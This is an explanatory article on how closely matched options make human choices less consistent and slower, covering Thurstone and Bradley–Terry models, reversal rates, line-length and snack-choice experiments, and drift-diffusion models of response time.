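# How closely matched options affect the consistency and speed of human choices

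## What is measured when people compare two options

A person asked which of two similar photographs is better may pick the first today and the second next week. Psychologists have studied this inconsistency since the nineteenth century, at first in judgments of weights, lights and lines, and economists have since found it in choices between gambles and between goods. When two options are close in value, people contradict themselves more often and usually take longer to answer. The strength of these tendencies matters to anyone who infers preferences from choices, including economists, market researchers and developers who train language models on human comparisons.

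The *utility difference* between two options is how much more one is worth to the chooser than the other, on a scale that a researcher infers from ratings, choices or a known physical quantity such as length. Plotting the probability of choosing one option against the utility difference gives the *choice curve*, which psychologists call the psychometric function. *Response time* is the time between the appearance of a pair and the person's answer. Plotting its mean against the utility difference gives the *time curve*, or chronometric function. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, count the rising choice curve among the most robust facts in psychology and describe the evidence for the time curve as overwhelming, at least for judgments of physical stimuli. They also note that, oddly, people spend longest on the decisions in which they have least to gain.

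A *reversal* occurs when a person is given the same pair again and chooses the other option. The *agreement rate* between two people who judge the same set of pairs is the share on which they choose the same option.

### Thurstone's model and the logistic form

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that people can give different answers when they compare the same two options more than once. He reasoned that the impression each option makes must fluctuate around its most common value. In his model, a person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. The closer the two options' most common impressions are, the more often the person picks the one that usually makes the weaker impression.

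Thurstone's law turns the proportion of choices into a distance:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two options on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of their fluctuations, and r is the correlation between those fluctuations. The term x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of times the person chose option 1. A 50–50 split gives x₁₂ = 0 and a distance of zero. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the spreads are equal and the fluctuations are uncorrelated, so the distance is 1.41 times x₁₂, in units of the common spread. Someone who prefers one handwriting sample to another 76% of the time (x₁₂ ≈ 0.71) therefore places it one unit higher.

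In the full equation, the effect of a utility gap depends on its size relative to the noise. People can reverse their choices often when comparing two ambiguous handwriting samples, but rarely when comparing two clear ones the same distance apart. A *near-tie* is therefore a pair whose utility difference is small compared with the noise in the person's choices, even if the difference looks large on another scale.

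Much later work uses a logistic curve in place of the normal one. In the Bradley–Terry model each option i has a positive worth πᵢ, and the probability of choosing i over j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Dividing top and bottom by πᵢ and treating the logarithm of worth as utility, up to a scale factor, gives the form that is most convenient here:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ))

Δ is the utility difference between the two options, and β is the person's sensitivity to it. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option, while at a very high β, they almost always choose the better one. Researchers can infer only the product βΔ from choices alone, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Claiming that one person faced "larger gaps" than another therefore requires an outside scale.

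Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it is now used in areas ranging from wine tasting to the development of language models. Hamilton and colleagues note that the logistic and normal versions usually fit data about equally well. The two are also close in theory, because Thurstone's account becomes exactly the Bradley–Terry model if its fluctuations follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a skewed bell curve.

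### Reversals and agreement

Suppose a person sees the same pair twice and chooses option A with probability p each time, and the second answer does not depend on the first. The person can reverse their choice by choosing A and then B, with probability p(1 − p), or B and then A, with the same probability. The chance of a reversal is therefore 2p(1 − p).

If two people answer independently and each chooses A with probability p, they both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)². They therefore agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals the probability that one of them gives the same answer twice, or 1 minus the reversal rate.

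| βΔ | Chance of choosing the better option, p | Reversal rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 39% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 21% | 79% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 9% | 91% |

Under these assumptions, the reversal rate cannot exceed 50 per cent. It falls by 11 points over the first step in the table and by 18 over the next, so a moderate increase in the difference between two options improves consistency less when they are nearly tied than when they are already slightly further apart.

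Studies report consistency in different ways, so their numbers are not interchangeable. Someone who picks the better option 90% of the time has an error rate of 10% but a reversal rate of 18%. Applying the formula to an average over many pairs can also give the wrong reversal rate. If half the pairs are exact ties and the other half have an obvious winner, the average probability of choosing a designated option (the winner, where there is one) is 0.75. The formula then gives a reversal rate of 37.5%, but the true rate is 25% because only the ties produce reversals.

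Memory can also violate the assumption that repeated answers are independent. A person who recalls the first answer may repeat it, and the reversal rate will then understate the noise. Experimenters commonly put other questions between the repeats for this reason.

### The circularity problem

Researchers cannot directly measure the utility difference between two photographs. Thurstone acknowledged this in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, where his law requires only the proportions of similar judgments, not a standard of correctness. Researchers can therefore scale opinions or children's drawings, but explaining consistency becomes harder. If a researcher estimates utility differences from a set of choices and then reports that those same choices are more consistent where the differences are large, the method has guaranteed part of the finding.

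Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, explain how closely matched options lead to more errors. In a random utility model, such as Thurstone's or the logistic model, a person chooses x over y when u(x) − u(y) + ε is above zero, where u is utility and ε is a random error. The usual versions assume that ε has the same distribution for every pair. If x is the better option, the person chooses y only when ε falls below −(u(x) − u(y)), which is more likely when the difference in utility is small. The assumption that every pair has the same error distribution may well be true, but fitting the model does not test it.

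Someone who makes every choice by tossing a coin might, by chance, split 7–3 on one pair of options shown ten times and 5–5 on another. If a researcher uses these choices to estimate a separate gap in value for each pair, the logistic model gives a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, for the first pair and zero for the second. The choices will lie exactly on the model's curve when plotted against those gaps, even though the person has no preferences.

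A model with one value per option leaves less room for such artefacts, because a few values must account for many pairs. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, applies such a model to a taste test of four variants of a product, with 372 comparisons spread over five pairs. The model has three free parameters to fit five proportions. It predicted that variant 2 would win about 116 of its 140 comparisons with variant 1, and the tasters chose it 112 times. For the much closer pair of variants 4 and 1, it predicted about 32 wins for variant 4 in 57 comparisons, and the tasters chose it 34 times. Bradley found no reason to doubt the model. This is decent evidence that the variants lie along a single scale, but weaker evidence that choices become more consistent as the gap between options widens, because the model assumes that they do.

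Choice frequencies can also misrepresent a preference when the noise is asymmetric. Suppose that a person's momentary utility difference favours x by 1 unit on 70% of occasions and y by 4 units on the other 30%. The person chooses x 70% of the time, but the average utility difference favours y by half a unit. A researcher who assumes symmetric noise will wrongly conclude that the person prefers x. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that response times can rule out such cases. If larger momentary differences produce faster answers, the choices of y in this example should be noticeably fast. When choices of y are instead slow enough compared with choices of x, a researcher can conclude that the person prefers x without knowing the distribution of the noise.

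The cleanest way to avoid circularity is to use a physical quantity in place of utility. Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, paid people according to the length of the line they chose. In the better-paid rounds, payment rose linearly from nothing at 120 pixels to $20 at 320 pixels, so each pixel was worth 10 cents and the largest gap, 40 pixels, was worth $4. The experimenters therefore knew which line was better, and by how much, before anyone chose. However, the gap in pixels does not fully capture how difficult a choice is. Under Weber's law, people's ability to tell two lengths apart depends on the ratio between them, so a 10-pixel gap should be easier to see between two short lines than between two long ones.

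Tastes have no objective measure, so for snacks or colours, researchers can ask people to rate each option separately and use the gap between the ratings. This avoids judging how close two options are from the same choices that closeness is meant to explain, but it adds a second source of noise, because ratings may not match how much a person values each option. Random error in the ratings tends to flatten the measured choice curve, so a weak effect of rating gaps on consistency does not prove that the underlying effect is weak.

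The third remedy is to fit utilities on one set of pairs and test them on another. In the first of their 2025 experiments on lotteries, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues used 20 pairs to estimate each participant's utility function and kept 37 others for the test. If a participant chose by tossing a coin, a chance 7–3 split in the first set would not predict their answers in the second. The researcher still has to assume some form for the utility function, and a poorly chosen form will make some of the estimated utility gaps inaccurate, but it will not produce a choice curve from random answers.

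The problem affects the time curve less, because estimating utilities from choices alone does not force response times to fall as the estimated gap between the options grows. The choice models above do not describe response times, so researchers use other models for that, such as the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it triggers a choice.

### Disagreement, error and change of mind

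The random term in these models can stand for misperception, passing shifts in one person's taste, or lasting differences between people. The same curve can fit all three, but only the first two would lead one person to choose differently when offered the same pair again.

Thurstone first stated his law for a single observer who judges each pair many times. He then extended it to a group whose members each judge every pair once, which he said required the extra assumption that the group's impressions of each option follow a normal curve. He thought this assumption was safe as long as prejudices about particular features did not split the group.

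When people differ in taste, their pooled answers can mislead badly. Suppose one person chooses A over B 90% of the time and another chooses it 10% of the time. Each reverses their choice on only 18% of repeats. They also agree with each other only 18% of the time, and their combined answers split 50–50, just as they would if both were indifferent. Bradley reports a small example in which two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times per pair. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons and the other chose it in 7 of 10. Together they chose the three diets 8, 12 and 10 times, out of 20 comparisons each, and the pooled figures showed no significant preference. Annotators, the people developers recruit to compare language model outputs, can differ in the same way, so a low agreement rate does not by itself identify a near-tie.

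A single person's reversal is also ambiguous. It may be an error, such as a misreading or a momentary misjudgment, or the person may have changed their mind. Two answers are not enough to tell which. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models*, use timing to distinguish the two. They assume that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of trials but may change between blocks, so any reversal within a block is an error. If reversals are more common between blocks than within them, the excess suggests changes of mind.

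The pattern of reversals across questions also helps distinguish errors from changes of mind. If someone reverses on twenty out of twenty choices between two sessions, independent errors are an unlikely explanation, since they would produce that result only about once in a million times even if every pair were an exact tie. A change of mind that affects all the questions together is far more plausible. The formula 2p(1 − p) does not apply to such a person, because it treats each answer as an independent draw with the same p. Some economists suggest a third possible explanation for reversals, that people who are repeatedly offered the same pair vary their answers on purpose because they prefer a mixture of the two options.

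## Judging digits, line lengths and colours

Someone who picks one line as the longer today and the other tomorrow has made a mistake at least once. A change of taste cannot explain a reversal when the judgment has a correct answer, whereas it might explain a reversed preference.

### Digits and lights

Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, timed people as they picked the larger of two digits shown side by side. The closer the two numbers were, the longer people took, so they were slower with 6 and 7 than with 2 and 7. This numerical distance effect appears reliably even in adults with decades of practice. Adults rarely get such questions wrong, so closeness can evidently slow people down without making their answers much less reliable.

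People are also slower to compare large digits than small ones at the same distance, which researchers call the magnitude effect. This effect and the effect of distance would both follow if response time depended on the ratio between the numbers, since 3 is a half larger than 2, while 9 is only an eighth larger than 8.

The psychologist James McKeen Cattell had already timed people comparing the intensities of lights and similarly found that closely matched lights took longer to compare. In 1902 he proposed using the time of perception to measure the difference between two intensities. The delay with lights makes sense because the eye gives imperfect information about brightness, and looking longer helps. But a printed 7 is perfectly clear, so looking at it longer adds nothing. Either people treat numbers somewhat like brightnesses, or a different process happens to produce a similar time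 curve.

### Does the distance effect require a noisy scale?

One explanation is that each digit evokes a position on an internal scale, and that this position varies from one occasion to the next, as Thurstone supposed for handwriting samples. The ranges for 6 and 7 overlap more than those for 2 and 7, so a person needs longer to be sure that 7 is higher than 6. If the variation grows with the size of the number, the ranges for 8 and 9 also overlap more than those for 2 and 3, which accounts for the magnitude effect.

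Moyer and Landauer also considered two processes that need no such scale, but neither explains the result well. People might remember each pair of digits with the right inequality sign, but memory alone gives no reason for 6 and 7 to take longer than 2 and 7. They might instead count the steps from one digit to the other, but then distant pairs should take longer.

A more promising alternative is that people attach rough labels to the digits. Suppose they label 1 to 4 "small" and 5 to 9 "large", and need an extra step whenever both digits have the same label. The extra step would be needed for seven of the eight pairs that are one apart, five of the seven that are two apart, three of the six that are three apart, one of the five that are four apart, and none of the rest. Average response time would therefore fall steadily with distance even though the labels never fluctuate.

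The labels also help explain a finding that the simple noise account does not predict. When both digits are small, people are faster to pick the smaller one than the larger one, and when both are large, they are faster to pick the larger. The overlap between 7 and 8 is the same whichever question the experimenter asks, so overlap cannot explain the difference. But if people have already labelled both digits "large", a question about which is larger fits the label. The magnitude effect, however, favours the noise account, because in this simple version of the label account, comparing 8 and 9 takes exactly as many steps as comparing 2 and 3.

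The Psychonomic Society's *More than a line* describes a study in which the psychologist Attila Krajcsi gave people many pairs of digits and a very similar task with patterns of dots. If people placed both on the same internal scale, it should not have mattered whether they saw digits or dots. His results instead suggested that people represent digits partly as symbols, and differently from dots. The distance effect alone is therefore weak evidence that people compare digits on a noisy scale.

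### Paying people to find the longer line

With lines, noise is much harder to rule out as an explanation, because people often choose the wrong one. In Duffy and Smith's line-length experiment, 119 people made 120 choices each, or 14,280 in total. Clicking on one half of the screen revealed the line there and hid the other, so people could see only one line at a time, but they could switch between them for as long as they liked.

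The two lines differed in length by between 1 pixel, or about half a millimetre, and 40 pixels. When the longer line was 240 pixels, people chose it 50.8% of the time at a difference of 1 pixel, 79.4% at 10 pixels and 99.6% at 40. Accuracy rose gradually with the difference, rather than jumping from guessing to always being right at some threshold.

The ratio between the lines predicts these results better than the gap in pixels. At a gap of 10 pixels, people were right 89.5% of the time when the longer line was 160 pixels, but only 78.2% of the time when it was 320. When the shorter line was 6.25% shorter than the longer one, accuracy was 89.5%, 91.6% and 90.8% for longer lines of 160, 240 and 320 pixels. Weber's law predicts this pattern. The same difference in payment therefore produced quite different rates of error, depending on how long the lines were.

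In a straight-line fit, response times fell by 0.129 seconds for each extra pixel of difference in length, so people took about five seconds less when the lines differed by 40 pixels than when they differed by 1. They also looked at the lines about four fewer times. Because people took longer and looked more often on close pairs, carelessness is a poor explanation for their errors there.

Wrong choices were slower than right ones, even after Duffy and Smith adjusted for the gap between the options. The estimated difference was about 2.3 seconds at the start of the session and close to zero by the end. Some of it may reflect differences between people or pairs that the adjustment missed, but wrong choices were still slower when they analysed the logarithm of response time.

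Duffy and Smith (2025), in *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, found a similar pattern with sets of two to six lines. Their three levels of difficulty differed in how close the lines were in length. From the easiest level to the hardest, mean response time rose from 10.0 to 16.1 seconds, and the share of choices that went to the longest line fell from 96.4% to 38.5%. The lower figure includes sets of six lines, in which a guess would succeed only one time in six. In sets of two lines, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

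### The shape of the noise

The normal and logistic choice curves are hard to tell apart, but the line experiment included enough choices to attempt a comparison. Duffy and Smith fitted 18 versions of a random utility model, each once with normal noise and once with Gumbel noise, which gives the logistic curve. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Gumbel noise scored better in 17 of the 18 versions.

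The one exception among the 18 cases deserves extra weight because that version fits the data best. In it, perceived length follows the logarithm of actual length, and each person has their own sensitivity and their own tendency to favour the left or right line. The two kinds of noise are practically tied in this version, at 12,748 for normal and 12,749 for Gumbel.

Differences between people may explain why the logistic curve describes the group well. The logistic curve allows more mistakes on easy pairs than the normal curve does. A group can produce the same excess of mistakes if everyone has normal noise but some people are much less accurate than others. Duffy and Smith checked their method on simulated data and found that it identified the true noise in 92% to 97% of cases. However, their simulated people were all identical, so the check does not rule out differences between people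 as the explanation, and the shape of the noise within one person remains unsettled.

The experiment more firmly supports the idea of a single scale. If people usually choose line a over b, and b over c, such a scale implies that they choose a over c at least as often as they make either of the other choices. The results met this condition, known as strong stochastic transitivity, in 54 of 56 sets of three lines. When Duffy and Smith simulated the experiment 100 times using a single noisy scale, the median was also 54, so chance can easily explain the two exceptions.

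### Giving people a way to express indifference

Forcing people to choose hides any indifference they may feel. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce imagined a long row of cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the last. A drinker would be indifferent between neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last. On this view, people are indifferent between options when the difference is small enough. Standard random utility models leave almost no room for indifference, because they assume that people's impressions of the options fluctuate, and two fluctuating impressions are almost never exactly equal.

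Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, tested how wide the range of indifference is. They showed 113 people 12 pairs of lines, in which the longer line was always 240 pixels and the other was between 1 and 30 pixels shorter. Each person saw each pair ten times. Five times they had to choose a line, and five times they could also express indifference, in which case the computer chose for them at random. Payment depended on the length of the chosen line, from nothing for 210 pixels to $10 for 240. The experimenters told everyone that one line was always longer.

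Reversal rates can also be calculated directly from their counts for each person. The rates below are the chance that two of a person's five forced choices on the same pair differ, averaged over all participants.

| Gap in pixels | Chose the longer line when forced | Reversal rate | Chose indifference when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 50% | 18.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 42% | 14.9% |
| 9 | 80.4% | 32% | 13.8% |
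| 15 | 91.0% | 16% | 9.0% |
| 20 | 96.5% | 5% | 6.0% |
| 30 | 98.6% | 2% | 2.1% |

These reversal rates are close to the rates the formula 2p(1 − p) gives for the whole group, which is 43% at 5 pixels, for example. Treating repeated answers as independent draws therefore works well for lines.

Indifference declined gradually as the difference between the lines grew. Its rate halved somewhere between 11 and 13 pixels, or about 5% of the line's length. A few people still chose the coin flip at 30 pixels, even though it was worth $5 on average and the longer line was worth $10. At 1 pixel, people's own choices were no better than chance, so the coin flip cost them nothing, yet they used it less than a fifth of the time.

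Individuals were also inconsistent in choosing indifference. In 518 cases, a person who saw the same pair five times chose indifference at least once, but they chose it all five times in only three of those cases. At the 1-pixel gap, a person who had chosen indifference on one occasion chose it on only about 32% of the others. A fixed threshold like the one in Luce's example cannot produce this pattern, because the same pair would always fall on the same side of it. For a threshold to explain the pattern, either the threshold or the impressions people compare with it would have to change between occasions.

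People also varied widely in how often they used the option. Twenty-one never chose it, and one chose it in 29 of 60 trials. More risk-averse people chose it more often, as did those who believed the computer's coin favoured other participants. Choosing it therefore reflects attitudes to the coin flip as well as an inability to tell the lines apart. Duffy and Smith add that some people may have randomised by themselves, picking left on one occasion and right on another, in which case use of the option would understate how often people were indifferent.

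Letting people opt out by choosing indifference did little to improve their accuracy when they picked a line. Their picks were right 79% of the time when they could opt out and 76% when they had to pick. Part of that small gain arose because they opted out more often on the hard pairs. Opting out took longer on average than picking the wrong line.

A later experiment suggests that people have some sense of when they are right, but that this sense is itself noisy. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs About Imperfect Perception*, Smith and Duffy measured confidence by letting people choose between lotteries with known odds and payments that depended on whether they had just picked the longer line. People were more confident when they had picked correctly, even after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of the pair. Yet most people's confidence differed when they saw an identical pair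 again. If people opt out when their confidence is low, this variation would make them indifferent to a pair on some occasions but not on others.

### From perception to liking

In 1937 the psychologist John Dashiell applied the method to preferences rather than perception. He timed people as they chose the colour they preferred from pairs at different distances in rank. Although there was no correct answer, they still took longer to choose between colours that were closer in rank.

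Ranks are a less precise scale than pixels. Someone may like their favourite colour far more than their second favourite but like the next five almost equally, so a difference of one rank can reflect a large or tiny difference in liking. Dashiell's result shows that closeness in liking slows people down, but not how many seconds a given difference in utility adds or saves.

Lines can be measured that way, and because the experimenters chose the differences in length, smaller differences almost certainly caused the extra errors. The experiments also show that people can choose inconsistently even when they know exactly what they want and earn more for choosing it. An economist who sees someone reverse a choice therefore cannot conclude that the person has no stable preference.

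Inconsistent choices between colours or meals may not have the same cause, because people could have changed their minds. Even with lines, Duffy and Smith could not separate sensitivity to length from sensitivity to money, because payment rose with length. They suggest separating the two by paying a flat amount for every correct answer.

Lines also differ from most goods because only one of their features matters. Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue that options are easier to compare when they are similar feature by feature, or when one comes closer to being better in every respect. Two job offers that are identical except for $100 in annual pay are close in value, yet almost anyone can choose between them immediately. If one job pays much more but has a much longer commute, the choice may be hard even though the overall difference in value is larger. Shubatt and Yang's measures of these trade-offs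 predicted errors and inconsistency in choices between goods with several features, between lotteries, and between payments at different times. For such choices, the difference in value alone is not enough to predict how consistent people will be.

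## Choosing between snacks and the drift-diffusion model

With snacks, people's own ratings can take the place of a measured length. In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) asked 39 students to go without food for three hours and then rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10 by how much they would like to eat each one at the end of the session. Each student then made 100 choices between pairs of snacks they had rated zero or higher, with no time limit. At the end, each student ate the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial.

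The students chose the higher-rated snack only 78% of the time. They chose it more often as the gap between the ratings widened, following a logistic curve. Response times fell by an average of 211 milliseconds for each extra point in the gap, so the students chose about a second faster with a five-point gap, the largest in the analysis, than with a tie.

The figure of 78% depends heavily on which pairs the students saw. Because the ratings in a pair could differ by at most five points, students faced none of the easiest choices, such as a snack rated 10 against one rated 1. Of the six food-choice studies reanalysed in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, two had a limit of five points, one of three points and one of one point, while two had no limit. Average accuracy therefore means something different in each study. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki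 (2015) also point out in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* that the students saw each pair only once, so the experiment measures how well choices match earlier ratings and contains no reversals.

The pattern does not depend on which foods people like. *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice* (Muratore, Hartnett and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 healthy people with 30 patients with anorexia nervosa, who consistently chose low-fat foods. Both groups chose more consistently and more quickly as the gap between their own ratings of the options widened. The gap affected response times more in the patients than in the healthy group.

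### How evidence turns into a choice

The *drift-diffusion model* explains the choice curve and the time curve with a single process. Researchers first applied it to judgments of sights and sounds, and later to choices between goods.

Suppose a student sees crisps on the left and chocolate on the right. The model has one running total of the evidence, which starts at zero unless the student already favours one side. Evidence for the crisps raises the total and evidence for the chocolate lowers it. When people judge moving dots on a screen, some of the noise in the evidence comes from the dots. A picture of a snack does not change, so the noise must come from the student. Krajbich and colleagues suggest that the brain picks out features of each food at random, one after another, and recalls how much it values them.

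The *drift*, v, is the average rate at which the total moves. In the model, drift is proportional to the utility difference, so v = kΔ for some constant k. Random noise pushes the total up and down around this average path. The student chooses the crisps when the total reaches an upper boundary, +a, and the chocolate when it reaches a lower boundary, −a. Response time is the time the total takes to reach a boundary plus a *non-decision time*, which covers seeing the pictures and pressing the key.

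When one snack is much better, the drift quickly carries the total to the correct boundary. In a near-tie the drift is weak, so the total takes longer to reach a boundary and noise can easily push it to the wrong one.

Kraemer, Fontanesi and colleagues (2020), in *Response time models separate single- and dual-process accounts of memory-based decisions*, give the formulas for the simplest version, in which the drift and the boundaries stay fixed. If v is the drift towards the better option and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then:

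accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

Here, tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The second formula is undefined at v = 0, but its value approaches a² as v shrinks towards 0.

The time formula follows from the accuracy formula. If p is the accuracy, the total finishes at +a with probability p and at −a with probability 1 − p, so its average finishing point is a(2p − 1), which equals a · tanh(av). The total moves at an average rate of v, so dividing its average finishing point by v gives the average time.

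The accuracy formula is the same logistic curve as before, with 2av in place of βΔ. Because v = kΔ, a person's sensitivity β equals 2ak, so it depends partly on how much evidence the person requires before choosing. Someone may therefore choose inconsistently because their preferences are weak or because they are in a hurry. At a drift of 0.5, moving the boundaries from ±1 to ±2 raises accuracy from 73% to 88%, but also raises the mean decision time from 0.92 to 3.05.

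### Time barely changes near a tie

The table below gives the predictions of a simple model with a = 1, and its times exclude non-decision time. Krajbich and colleagues fitted this version of the model, which does not include where people look. By their rounded estimates, one rating point corresponds to a drift of 0.5 and one unit of time to 2.5 seconds, so the table can be converted to snack ratings and seconds.

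| Rating gap | Drift, v | Accuracy | Mean decision time | Same time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 1.2 |

Going from a tie to a one-point gap raises accuracy by 23 percentage points but shortens the decision by only 8%. Going from two points to four raises accuracy by 10 points and shortens the decision by more than a third. Close to a tie, accuracy rises in proportion to the drift, while mean decision time falls in proportion to the square of the drift. At a drift of 0.1, for example, accuracy is 55%, but the mean time is still 0.997. Response times can therefore separate hard choices from easy ones, but they are nearly useless for telling an exact tie from a mild preference.

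When the gap is large, widening it further affects decision time more than accuracy. Doubling the drift from 2 to 4 adds less than two percentage points to accuracy but roughly halves the decision time. This could explain why adults take longer to compare 6 and 7 than 2 and 7, even though they hardly ever get either wrong. Both comparisons may be in the range where accuracy is already close to its maximum but decisions still get faster as the gap grows.

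The model also predicts that people will be slowest when they are equally likely to choose either option. Kraemer and colleagues used this prediction to analyse an experiment in which 90 people had to remember which snacks lay behind squares on a screen. When people remembered one snack and had forgotten the other, they tended to choose the one they remembered, even if they liked it somewhat less than the average snack. They may have compared every remembered snack with a low standard, or they may have sometimes picked whatever they remembered without considering its value and otherwise compared it fairly with the average.

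These two explanations predict almost the same choices, so Kraemer and colleagues needed response times to tell them apart. If people always use a low standard, their slowest decisions should involve snacks close to that standard. If they sometimes choose from memory alone, their slowest decisions should involve snacks of average value, because a snack's value affects difficulty only in the fair comparisons. The response times favoured the low standard.

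### Why wrong choices are often slower

In the simplest model, right and wrong choices on the same pair take equally long on average. Flipping any path that the total might follow to the correct boundary upside down gives a path that reaches the wrong boundary at the same moment. The drift makes the original path exp(2av) times as likely as the flipped one, however long the path is, so quick and slow choices are equally accurate.

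Errors can still be slower on average than correct choices when pairs vary in difficulty. If half the pairs have a drift of 0.5 and the other half a drift of 2, with a = 1, wrong choices take 0.90 units of time on average and right choices take 0.67, because about 94% of the errors occur on the hard pairs. A slow choice is more likely to be wrong here only because the pair is more likely to be hard. Someone who already knew how hard each pair was could not use the time to better predict whether the choice was right.

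People often depart from this prediction. In Duffy and Smith's experiment with lines, wrong choices were slower even after adjustment for the difference in length. The model can produce slow errors on a single pair if the boundaries move closer together over time. The ratio of right to wrong choices at time t is then exp(2v·b(t)), where v is the drift and b(t) is the height of the boundary. With a drift of 0.5, choices are 73% accurate when the boundary is at 1, but only 62% accurate when it has fallen to 0.5. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) prove in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* that, for a given drift, accuracy falls steadily with time if and only if the boundary does.

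Errors will also be slow if the drift varies from one occasion to the next. A student who recalls a good packet of crisps will choose them quickly. On another day, with only vague memories of both snacks, the same student will take longer and be more likely to pick the one they usually like less. In the model, the same pair is an easy choice on the first day and a hard one on the second.

### Choosing without knowing how close the options are

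Fudenberg and colleagues ask when a person should stop deliberating if each second of deliberation lowers their utility. Fixed boundaries are the best policy for someone who knows the size of the utility difference but not which option is better. For example, a person might know that one of two envelopes contains exactly $10 more than the other. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, they should attribute this to bad luck and keep deliberating, because picking the right envelope would still gain them $10.

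Someone choosing a snack usually lacks this knowledge. In the version that Fudenberg and colleagues propose, the chooser starts with only a rough idea of how good each option is and learns more as the evidence arrives. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, the two options are probably about equally good, so there is little to gain from finding out which is better. New evidence also changes the chooser's mind less and less. The variance of their belief about each option after time t is

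σₜ² = 1/(1/σ₀² + t/α²)

where σ₀² is the variance at the start and α measures the noise in the evidence. The chooser should stop once the expected utility difference exceeds a threshold, which falls steadily towards zero.

The boundary on the running total also eventually falls to zero, roughly in proportion to 1/t, though it can rise for a while first. Accuracy on a particular pair therefore may not decline steadily with decision time. But if the chooser's initial beliefs are right on average, accuracy over many different pairs never increases as decision time grows.

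This offers one explanation for why people spend longest on the choices in which they have least to gain. They do not know at first that the options are nearly equal, and they spend some of the time finding out. But they do eventually give up. Fudenberg and colleagues note that the simple model, in which the boundaries never fall, predicts that people will deliberate longer over near-ties than they actually do.

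The same reasoning implies that response times from different kinds of choice are not comparable. A person is probably more uncertain at first about the value of two houses than of two lunches, so they should spend longer choosing between the houses even if the utility difference is the same. People who mind delay more will also choose sooner and make more mistakes, so faster people can be less accurate than slower people even if each person's faster choices are more accurate than their slower ones.

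The snack experiment only partly fits this account. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated a boundary for each of the 39 students and found that it fell significantly over time for 36 of them. But only 12 were significantly slower when they chose the lower-rated snack. Seven were slower on average when they chose the higher-rated one, though none significantly so. Each student made only about 20 choices against their ratings, so a real difference would often be hard to detect.

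The estimated boundaries may also be unreliable, because Fudenberg and colleagues assumed that the gap between the ratings equals the true utility difference. If the ratings contain errors, pairs with the same rating gap will have different drifts, and this alone can make wrong choices slower. Researchers who fit a model that ignores the errors may then mistake this slowness for the effect of a falling boundary.

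A 2018 experiment by Bhui, which Fudenberg and colleagues describe, avoids the problem. People judged whether more dots were moving left or right, and their pay was proportional to the number moving in the direction they chose, so the experimenter knew the exact difference in payoff. Quicker answers were more accurate, and a falling boundary fit the data better than a fixed one. This is better evidence for falling boundaries, though it comes from a perceptual task rather than from choices between foods.

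Even a falling boundary would not prove that people stop at the best possible moment. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the cost of each further second can change freely during the decision, almost any boundary is optimal for some pattern of costs. They can make firm predictions only because they assume that the cost stays constant.

### Where people look

Fudenberg and colleagues also show that a chooser who can divide attention freely and starts out equally uncertain about both options learns fastest by attending to them equally. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends the analysis to a chooser who is more uncertain about one option and so studies only that one at first. Faster choices are still at least as accurate as slower ones.

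Real attention is less tidy. Krajbich and colleagues tracked the students' eyes and found that, at a given rating gap, students were more likely to choose the snack they had looked at for longer. To account for this, the researchers let the drift depend on gaze. While a student looks at the left snack, the drift towards it is proportional to

r(left) − θ · r(right)

where r is the rating and θ is the weight on the snack that the student is not looking at. The formula is reversed when they look at the right snack. A θ of 1 gives back the standard model, and the best estimate for the group was 0.3.

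If both snacks have a rating of 7, the total moves towards whichever one the student is looking at, with a strength of 7 − 0.3 × 7 = 4.9 rating points. If the left snack has a rating of 5 and the right one 8, looking left still moves the total left, with a strength of 2.6, but looking right moves it right with a strength of 6.5. The better snack usually wins unless the student spends much longer looking at the worse one. When the ratings are nearly equal, a small difference in looking time can determine the choice. The same person could therefore reverse a choice because their eyes moved differently, even if their preferences stayed the same.

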